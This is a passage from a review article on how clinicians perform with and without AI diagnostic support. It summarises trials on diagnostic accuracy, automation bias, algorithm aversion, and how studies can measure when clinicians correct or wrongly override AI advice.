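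Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested conditions closer to everyday practice. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, voiced by a language model that answered only what the physician asked. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, processed the conversation as it happened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. After adjustment, the physician's final three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the system and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The gain for the physician's first-ranked diagnosis was 9.2 points, but the interval included zero (−1.0 to 20.1).

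Consultations with the system took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. That extra time doesn't seem to explain the gain, which remained when Cusacovich and colleagues adjusted for consultation length. They deliberately chose hard cases, so the result is weak evidence about routine clinic work. At least one author is affiliated with the system's manufacturer.

In neither of these newer trials did the comparison group have reference sources. They are therefore not unaided clinicians in the usual sense. Cusacovich and colleagues made this choice on purpose, to isolate what the system contributed. Among the vignette and simulation trials, the gains were larger where the comparison group could not look things up:

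| Task | AI system | Could the comparison group look things up? | Gain with AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (Goh and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Yes | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Management decisions | GPT-4 | Yes | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Ten-item diagnosis lists for published cases | AMIE | Yes | 7.3 |
| Spoken consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
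| Kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | GPT-5 | No | 20.3 |

The middle row comes from a study that Barone and colleagues describe, with 20 clinicians and 302 cases. Clinicians using AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations, listed the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for clinicians using ordinary search tools.

Some of the benefit clinicians get from a language model may be available from a textbook or search engine. But the trials in the lower rows also used newer models and different cases, and five trials are too few to separate these effects. A hospital that wants to predict its own gain should look for a trial that used a current model and let the comparison group look things up.

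Training might also matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and others in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians first took a course on using AI. Those with the language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the course or from the setting. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite the "Tool to Teammate" trial, in which structured ways of working with an AI improved physicians' accuracy.

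### Where AI alone did better

GPT-5 alone included the right diagnosis in 77.1% of the kidney cases, about 20 percentage points more than the clinicians who had seen its suggestions. As with the strong system in the earlier hypothetical table, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

The revisions show how that happened. In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The final answer was right in 85 of these and wrong in 93. When the clinician was right at first and the suggestion was wrong, the final answer was wrong in only 1 of 69 cases. So nearly all the loss in accuracy came from clinicians rejecting correct advice, much as in the four studies of images and heart traces where review lowered the AI's accuracy. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and cite interviews in which physicians describe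 filtering the AI's output through their own reasoning.

That habit is sensible for a clinician who is usually right. In this study, clinicians' first answers were right about a quarter of the time and GPT-5's about three-quarters, so adopting its suggestion by default would have been much more accurate. Clinicians using an unfamiliar system in an unpaid online study had little reason to know either figure.

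Results from the spoken consultations were less clear. Cusacovich and colleagues compared the physicians' final three diagnoses with the system's own output and found no significant difference between assisted physicians and AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24, where 1 means no difference, and the interval of 0.45 to 3.44 is wide enough that either could be much better. They conclude that the trial does not establish complementarity.

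Their counts for the physician's first-ranked diagnosis are enough to apply the break-even rule roughly, assuming that physicians who agreed with a correct suggestion were also correct. In the 140 assisted consultations, the system's main suggestion was correct 89 times. The physicians agreed with it in 73 of those and ranked another diagnosis first in 16, a harmful override rate of 18%. In the 51 consultations where the system was wrong, they gave the correct diagnosis 6 times, a correction rate of 12%. The physicians' review therefore lowered the number of correct first diagnoses from 89 to 79.

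The system also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where the physicians couldn't see its suggestions. When its suggestion was wrong, these physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 14 of 47 consultations, or 30%. If they are a fair guide to what the assisted physicians knew, seeing the suggestion prevented more than half of the corrections the assisted physicians could have made. The counts are small and the analysis was unplanned, but the result fits the finding outside medicine that people's errors come to resemble an AI's once it assists them.

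The "AI alone" system in these consultations still depended on the physician, because it could use only the information that the physician's questions had drawn out of the patient. Its diagnoses would have been worse if the physician had been a worse interviewer. This dependence is hidden in vignettes, so Bentegeac and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about replacing clinicians from GPT-5's lead on neatly defined cases that each had a single diagnosis.

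AMIE has been able to take the history itself, at least from simulated patients. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which AMIE and 20 primary care physicians conducted text consultations in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 aspects of quality, but the physicians were typing to patient actors through an unfamiliar interface, which is not how they normally work. Barone and colleagues report a 2026 study with 21 physicians and 100 scenarios spread over several visits, in which AMIE's management decisions were no worse than the physicians'. Both studies compare AI alone with unaided clinicians and have no assisted arm, so they can't show what a clinician would add to AMIE.

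Beyond these trials, the literature doesn't support the conclusion that language models now generally outperform doctors. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort through 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the results, models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and won less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used older models, so the percentage probably understates what current systems can do. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, because most of the trials in which AI alone wins comfortably used vignettes.

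Some experiments rule out complementarity by design. Ba Srada and colleagues describe one in which 121 clinicians judged remotely whether patients had strep throat, with help from an AI system whose advice was always right. The clinicians' predictions improved, but they could at best have matched the system. They also asked for confirmatory tests in about half of the negative cases with the AI, compared with 30% with the Centor score, a familiar points rule. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this increase in testing.

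### Comparisons with real patients

The closest thing to a comparison of AI alone with clinicians in ordinary care comes from 461 virtual urgent-care visits included in a review by Ba Srada and colleagues. An AI system interviewed the patient and proposed a diagnosis and plan, and a physician then made the final recommendation. Reviewers later rated the AI's proposal optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's in 67.1%. They preferred the AI's in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, and considered the two equally good in the rest. The AI more often identified warning signs and followed guidelines. Physicians were better at adapting to what they learned from the patient and at avoiding needless emergency department visits.

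If the physicians read the AI's proposal before deciding, this result is evidence from real patients that review can make recommendations worse. But nobody knows how many did, so the physicians' arm can't be clearly classified as assisted or unaided. The reviewers could also tell which recommendations came from the AI, the study left out cases in which the AI had low confidence, and the company behind the system had a commercial interest in the result. Ba Srada and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high. The reviewers rated the quality of the advice, so the comparison doesn't show whether following the AI's recommendations would have made patients healthier.

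In a much larger set of records, covering 102,059 virtual primary care visits, the physician's final diagnosis appeared on the AI's list 84.2% of the time and at the top of it 60.9% of the time. These figures measure only agreement, because the physicians had access to the list when they decided and their decision served as the reference standard. Without an unaided arm or an independent diagnosis, the figures can't show whether assisted physicians did better than unaided physicians or than AI alone.

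For narrower tasks, randomised trials with real patients have firmly established that AI support improves on unaided clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two trials of software that marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first trial (685 patients) and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second (1,058 patients). In a large Swedish trial, breast screening with AI support also detected more cancers.

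The colonoscopy trials have no AI-alone arm, and probably couldn't, since the software can't steer the instrument or remove what it finds. They show that clinicians find more adenomas with AI than without it (augmentation), but they don't test whether the combination also outperforms AI alone (complementarity). They also don't show that patients benefit, because the extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small and neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of colorectal cancer.

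A trial has tested AI alone on real patients for one task, screening people with diabetes for eye damage. Sánchez describes the system, which works without a specialist reading the images. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These results met the targets the researchers had agreed in advance, but the trial did not compare the system with clinicians who had its help.

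### What the pooled studies add

Averaging over many experiments reduces the effect of chance, but it also mixes very different tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results on different scales, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

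People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (interval 0.53 to 0.74), a fairly large effect. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On average, the studies showed augmentation but no complementarity, and *AutoAnalysis* later found the same pattern in a larger collection. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and the tasks ranged from detecting fake hotel reviews to classifying birds.

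Vaccaro and colleagues infer that, on the measures used in the experiments, using either the human or the AI alone would have been better than combining them. That holds only for someone who knows beforehand which of the two is better. The analysis identifies the better one from the results, and when an experiment has few cases, part of its lead is luck, so the true shortfall of the combination is probably a little smaller than 0.23. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system and clinic.

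*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises another objection. It re-analyses the same 74 papers and argues that the disappointing average reflects designs that paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible for medicine. A clinician who spends an hour on six vignettes without feedback can't learn which kinds of patient the system gets wrong. The trials may therefore underestimate what she could do after a year with the same system if she were told how her cases turned out.

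The pooled evidence from medicine alone is thinner. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, but only two could be combined for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether AI improved or reduced accuracy. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave an average gain of 4.88 points (0.65 to 9.12) with AI. Wang and colleagues calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested AI alone, assisted clinicians did not always outperform it.

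A larger 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of clinicians working with AI of all kinds. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity was less common than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which reviews 140 studies without pooling them, also finds that most report a benefit from the combination. Most of those studies measured short-term task performance and did not follow patients.

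In all of these analyses, AI assistance usually helps the clinician. In those that also compare the combination with AI alone, adding a clinician improves the results less reliably. The findings are similar partly because the analyses draw on overlapping literature, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. A review of published experiments can also only describe arrangements that researchers have tried. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person received the AI's input and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

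### Which tasks and clinicians benefited

Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with bounded detection tasks, such as spotting a polyp, but not with open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The claim about detection is well supported. The claim about reasoning relies on the trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez calls the only randomised trial of such reasoning. But the kidney trial was also randomised and open-ended, and it found a large benefit. It is more defensible to say that the gains in detection were shown with real patients, while the gains in reasoning were shown with written or simulated cases.

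Vaccaro and colleagues instead divide tasks into choosing from a fixed set of options and creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations on choosing tasks and better by 0.19 on creative ones, although the gain could be chance. They suggest that the AI can take over the routine parts of creative work while the person supplies the ideas. This distinction doesn't explain why GPT-4 helped with management plans, because the diagnostic trial also asked for free-text answers.

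Difficulty seems a more promising explanation. In the spoken consultations, the system improved accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and by 31.1 points in the next hardest. It made almost no difference in the third quarter, and in the easiest quarter physicians did 7.7 points worse with it. If difficulty were the explanation, a clinic could usefully switch the system on only for hard cases.

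However, much of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if physicians without the system often got it wrong. There were 40 cases and 120 unassisted consultations, so each case's difficulty score rests on about three answers. If three physicians happen to miss a diagnosis, the case counts as hard, and the next physicians to see it will probably do better whether or not they have AI. The reverse happens with easy cases. For this reason, Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis. A proper test would rate the difficulty of each case beforehand, using other physicians.

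Their results for individual physicians have the same flaw. The weakest quarter of physicians gained 34.8 points with the system and the strongest quarter lost 3.0, but they ranked physicians by scores from the same trial's unassisted consultations, and each physician had only between 5 and 13 of these. A physician who scored low by chance without the system would appear to benefit from it.

Other trials measured experience independently and found no clear effect. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 added 3 points for residents and half a point for fully qualified physicians. It added 5 points for doctors who used it more than once a month and nothing for the rest. All of these differences could easily be due to chance. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant variation by experience, specialty or previous use of language models, but they acknowledge that their trial was too small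 to detect any but very large differences. These results therefore do not prove that everyone benefits equally.

Years of experience may also be a poor way to predict who benefits from AI. AXIS Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports on a study led by Harvard Medical School in which AI helped some radiologists and interfered with the work of others. The researchers do not yet fully understand which individual differences explain this. If that's right, a hospital can't use job titles to predict who will benefit and would have to measure each reader's performance with and without the system.

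The best-supported factor in whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone is which of the two is more accurate. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations (interval 0.28 to 0.66) when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.71) when the AI was more accurate. The seven clinical reading studies that Campagner and colleagues collected show the same pattern.

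Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together only 69%. Better judgement is a reasonable explanation, but the break-even rule alone explains some of the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its users needed the same ratio of corrections to harmful overrides to break even, and people who know more of the answers will reach that ratio more easily.

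A more accurate AI still helps its user more. The gain over people working alone was 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better than the person, and about 0.46 when the person was better. In the review by Chen and colleagues, language models least often outperformed experienced clinicians working on realistic cases, so checks by these clinicians are the most likely to improve on the model's own decisions.

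## Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Over-reliance and under-reliance have separate rates, and the same clinician can have a problem with both, so they are not opposite ends of a single scale of trust. If a hospital warns her to be more sceptical, she will probably correct more of the system's errors but also reject more of its correct answers. If it urges her to trust the system more, she will probably do both less often.

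### Deliberately wrong advice

In ordinary care, nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, so researchers who study over-reliance often plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and conventional resources. Half the physicians received unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes.

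The physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). They ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion misled the physicians who read it.

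These scores give a rough estimate of both rates if they cover all six vignettes and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones. Physicians would then have ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with a flawed suggestion, which is their correction rate. Their harmful override rate would be 9.5%, the share of cases they got wrong despite error-free suggestions. By the break-even rule, review by these physicians would improve on any system that is right less than about 87% of the time. That figure is very approximate because each group had only 22 physicians, but it shows that oversight can be useful even when wrong advice greatly reduces physicians' accuracy.

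The trial shows, unsurprisingly, that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but because both groups had AI advice, it does not show whether a partly unreliable AI is worse than none. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include a baseline without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations based on the X-ray image. A model with systematically biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%.

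Biased advice therefore lowered these clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as standard advice raised it. If about one prediction in five were biased in this way, the clinicians would have done as well without AI. Explanations, which regulators had hoped would expose such errors, raised accuracy with the biased model only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians today may be warier, because the experiment ended in January 2023 and two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be biased by patients' demographics.

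Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against following wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. In it, Xu suggests that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. If that's right, experience should help less when the disease is unfamiliar.

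### Learning from outcomes

A clinician who can't spot an error in a single case might still notice, over many patients, that the system's advice doesn't match what happens to them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. The instructions explained that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In reality, the AI's labels made no difference to recovery. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100:

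| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
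| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' ratings were nearly the same in the two experiments, although the drug worked in one and did nothing in the other. In both, they believed the drug worked better for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

The physicians' own decisions made this mistake easier. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these recovery rates would probably have thought the labels were correct. She had to compare treated patients across the two groups to discover that the labels were wrong. She also needed untreated patients to judge the drug itself, but the average physician left only about 3 of her 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

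In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. But a physician who remembered only the patients who took the drug and got better would have counted about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and 8 others, and could have mistaken that for evidence.

These results give less reason to expect that clinicians will learn a system's faults through long use alone. A doctor who follows a system's advice never sees what would have happened if she had ignored it. In a real clinic, the outcome may also appear months later or at another hospital.

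However, the task was highly artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it could therefore have been reasonable. That argument is more convincing for the first few patients than for the sixtieth, and it doesn't explain why physicians rated a useless drug so highly. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the rest, so asking clinicians how much they trust a system may be a poor way to identify who relies on it too much.

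### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that misleading information from any source will make physicians' diagnoses worse. On this view, the trial by Qazi and colleagues found an effect of wrong advice that may not be specific to AI. Earlier work by Vinas and colleagues supports the objection. Members of the public made the same mistakes on the same drug task when the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI.

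To settle the question, a trial would need a group of physicians who receive the same wrong suggestions, identically worded but presented as a human colleague's opinion. If the suggestions did more harm when physicians believed they came from an AI, that would be automation bias in the strict sense. Another group, given no suggestions, would show how much harm wrong advice does regardless of its source. This design would not show whether a language model's fluent writing makes its errors more misleading. Testing that would require errors that human colleagues had actually made, in their own words.

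A hospital estimating how many of a system's errors its clinicians will catch can ignore the objection, because the harm to the patient is the same either way. The objection matters more for prevention, because a course on the limitations of AI addresses only part of the problem if doctors are equally vulnerable to a wrong note from a colleague.

*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) varied the source of advice while keeping its accuracy the same, but did not plant errors. The researchers gave 372 Danish primary care physicians vignettes of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. The result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar test, for half the physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for the rest. The researchers told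 both groups that the result would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one.

The dipstick changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI tool changed them by 41% less. About a third of physicians (34%) mostly ignored the AI tool, compared with 7% for the dipstick. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, which is the opposite of a general bias towards machines. Physicians who distrusted the tool or complained that they couldn't see how it worked were more likely to ignore it. Those who ignored it did not prescribe antibiotics noticeably better or worse than their colleagues.

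The AI's result overlaps more than a dipstick result with what the physician already knew. The AI tool used the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which were in the vignette, while a dipstick tests the patient's urine. A physician who allowed for this overlap would discount the AI's result somewhat. Huang and colleagues therefore aren't quite right that a perfectly rational physician would respond equally to two results with the same accuracy. But the overlap probably explains little of the 41%, because the same physicians failed to allow for a much more obvious overlap later in the survey.

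The tool was also unfamiliar to the doctors, who had used the comparison test for years. A new laboratory test with the same stated accuracy might have met similar resistance.

### Rejecting correct advice

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to measure over-reliance and under-reliance in the same readers. Eight practising radiologists from the US, Turkey and Italy each read prostate MRI scans from 75 patients and decided whether each patient had clinically significant cancer. Biopsy results were used to judge whether the diagnoses were correct. For each scan, the radiologist made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then revise their own.

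The radiologists were right in 63.2% of readings on their own and 66.2% after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The AI alone was right in 69.3%, although the difference between the AI and the assisted radiologists could be chance. Their 600 readings break down as follows:

| Radiologist's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Readings | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 307 | 304 |
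| Right | Wrong | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 29 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 112 | 0 |

Radiologists abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI only 8 times. When their diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own 80 times, or in nearly three-quarters of such cases. Overall, they corrected 35% of the AI's errors and replaced 20% of its correct answers with wrong ones. The first rate was 1.7 times the second, but it needed to be 2.3 times the second for the radiologists to match the accuracy of the AI alone.

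More scepticism about the AI's answers would hardly have helped. In 112 of the 184 readings where the AI was wrong, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. If she had never given up a right diagnosis, her correction rate could have risen only from 35% to 39%. Following the AI every time would have gained 83 right answers and lost all 64 corrections, a net improvement of 19 in 600 readings, but no one would then be checking for the AI's errors.

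The radiologists' review increased both missed cancers and false alarms. They found 16 cancers that the AI had missed but dismissed 20 that it had found, and they overruled 48 of its false alarms but raised 63 of their own. The review therefore did harm, regardless of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

At least a month later, the same radiologists saw a summary of their results, including their own accuracy, the AI's, and how often changing their minds had been right. They had to answer a question about the figures to show that they had read them. They then read 100 scans, half of them repeats, with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start. Their correction rate was 32% and their harmful override rate was 18%, both close to the earlier figures. But the AI was right in 76% of this set, so to match its accuracy their correction rate now had to be 3.2 times their harmful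 override rate, and it was still about 1.7 times. They were right in 69.6% of readings, and the AI's lead over them had grown from about 3 percentage points to about 6.

On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. The feedback seems to have achieved little, but the researchers began showing the AI's answer first at the same time, so one change may have helped while the other did harm. The radiologists' opinion of the AI didn't improve either. They rated its accuracy 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, although they had seen figures showing that it was more accurate than most of them.

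In the second round of the study, radiologists caught 15 of the AI's missed cancers (47%) and 46 of its false alarms (29%). Chen and colleagues also say that the radiologists were better at catching false alarms, but they caught more of them only because the AI produced five times as many false alarms as missed cancers. The 47% figure is unreliable because the missed cancers came from only four patients, but it doesn't support the claim.

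The study's most encouraging result came from combining the radiologists' readings. In the first round, a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was right for 55 of the 75 scans, and the AI was right for 52. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but its method drew samples of 400 results from the vote's 75, which makes a difference of three scans look more certain than it is. In the second round, the vote was right for 75 of 100 scans and the AI for 76. Averaging out individual radiologists' errors is sensible, but few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for every scan.

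### Both failures behind an average of zero

Over-reliance and under-reliance can cancel each other out. Digital Health Insights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023) reports on an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 180 radiologists in the US and Vietnam diagnosed chest X-rays. They had either the image alone or the image with the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert had outperformed two out of three radiologists in earlier tests, and the researchers told participants that it was highly accurate. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy by almost 5%, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

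The article's explanation, that radiologists ignored the AI and trusted their gut, can't fully account for the result. The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the radiologist was uncertain and made them worse when the radiologist was certain. If radiologists had ignored the AI whenever they felt sure, it could not have affected those diagnoses, so they must have given it too much weight. Diagnoses also got worse when the AI was uncertain, which suggests that a middling probability confused radiologists who would have managed without it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, for most cases, either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone.

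Averages can also hide differences between people, like those in the Harvard-led study of radiologists by Yu and colleagues. Radiologists also differed in the newer, much smaller prostate study. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, one changed her mind in 6 of 8 cases and another in 2 of 22. Advice to trust the AI more would have helped the second radiologist but done little for the first.

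### Why reliance goes wrong

The best-measured cause is correlation neglect, the double counting of shared evidence that Amin and colleagues built their model around. In the last part of the Danish survey, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told half of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, so the dipstick gave them no new information. They still changed their estimates as much as physicians who believed the two results were separate.

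The mistake also affected treatment. For patients with the same symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after the positive AI result alone. More than three-quarters thought it was important to see the dipstick separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the algorithm. Huang and colleagues note that Agarwal and colleagues found the same neglect among radiologists. These findings give some experimental support to the assumption behind Amin and colleagues' model.

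Danish physicians also misread the AI's results. Given the AI's stated accuracy, a positive result should raise a 50% probability of infection to 67%, while a negative one should lower it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians treated dipstick results that way, but they changed their estimates about equally after positive and negative AI results. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to stop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from medical training, which teaches doctors to use this dipstick to rule out infections but gives them no such rule for the AI.

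Anchoring, or staying too close to one's first opinion, is a popular explanation for under-reliance. The prostate radiologists changed their first diagnosis in only 20% of disagreements with the AI. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a well-founded belief that the AI was unreliable, or reluctance to admit a mistake. To isolate anchoring, a study would have to randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's answer before or after forming their own, and change nothing else. Anchoring could also cause over-reliance if a clinician sees the AI's answer first and stays too close to it.

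Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or notice evidence that fits what one already believes, might explain the results of Vinas and colleagues. Physicians gave the drug mainly to patients for whom they expected it to work. Among the "less sensitive" patients, physicians who gave it more often also rated it as more effective (the correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). Vinas and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the choice of patients caused the ratings. If a coin toss decided who received the drug and physicians still rated it higher for the "highly sensitive" group, the label itself would explain the difference.

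Clinicians may also misjudge their own accuracy. A clinician who thinks she is right 80% of the time, but is right only 63% of the time, will keep too many of her own answers. The feedback in the prostate study should have corrected such a belief, but reliance barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the order of the answers changed too. A radiologist can also accept that the AI is better on average and still feel sure about the scan in front of her.

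### How to estimate both rates in one study

To apply the break-even rule, a hospital needs the correction rate *c* and the harmful override rate *h* for the same clinicians using the same system. A study can estimate both rates only if it includes wrong advice, to measure *c*, and correct advice, to measure *h*. It also needs an independent correct answer for each case, such as a biopsy result.

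Estimating *c* and *h* requires many wrong recommendations and many right ones. If *c* is about 40%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 wrong recommendations. If *h* is about 3%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 280 right ones. A system that is right 97% of the time would have to handle about 3,000 cases to produce 90 errors, so researchers usually have to include a higher proportion of errors than the system would normally make.

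An early Japanese trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, had a suitable structure for studying how physicians respond to correct and incorrect advice. In January 2021, 22 physicians read 16 vignettes, eleven of them with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and eleven without. The list included the right diagnosis for only eight of the vignettes, so the physicians who had it made 88 decisions with good advice and 88 with bad advice. The unaided group's results showed how hard each case was without AI. The trial's weakness is that all 88 decisions with bad advice concerned the same eight patients, so one unusually deceptive case would affect every physician who read it.

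A clinician who notices that half the advice in a study is wrong will become suspicious, which will probably raise both *c* and *h*. Her rates would then be weak evidence of how she would behave with a system that is wrong 3% of the time. Researchers could check this by giving different groups different proportions of wrong advice. If the rates stay about the same, the hospital can combine them with the system's true accuracy. If they don't, the hospital needs a longer study with a realistic proportion of errors.

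It also matters whether researchers plant the errors or use the system's own. When researchers plant errors, they can give the same case to some clinicians with right advice and to others with wrong advice, so any difference must come from the advice. But a system's own errors are likely to fall on difficult cases, where the clinician is often wrong as well. The prostate radiologists had independently made the same mistake in 61% of the readings where the AI was wrong. If researchers plant errors in easy cases, clinicians will catch more of them and *c* will come out too high. A system's own errors are therefore better for estimating how many a hospital's clinicians will catch, though planted errors are better for finding out why clinicians follow wrong advice.

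It helps to know what each clinician would have decided without the AI. The simplest method is to ask clinicians before they see the advice, but this may change how they respond to it. A study can avoid that problem by asking only a random half of them, or by running the AI in the background for a group that does not see its advice, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in their simulated consultations. When consulting the AI is optional, the study should also record who opened the advice. Otherwise a high correction rate may come from physicians who never saw the advice.

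## Ways of reviewing a recommendation and their measured effects

After buying a system, a hospital can still decide what the clinician sees, when she sees it, and what she must do before deciding. These choices can change both the correction rate *c* and the harmful override rate *h*, and a practice that improves one may worsen the other. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a new warning message raises a clinician's correction rate by 20 percentage points and her harmful override rate by 3. She makes 20 more corrections and 27 more harmful overrides, so the warning results in 7 fewer right decisions. If the system is right in only 800 of 1,000 cases, the same warning results in 16 more right decisions.

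Trials of review practices often report only an overall score, which depends on how often the AI was wrong in that trial. The trials below all used written cases, stored images or simulated exchanges, so none shows an effect on real patients.
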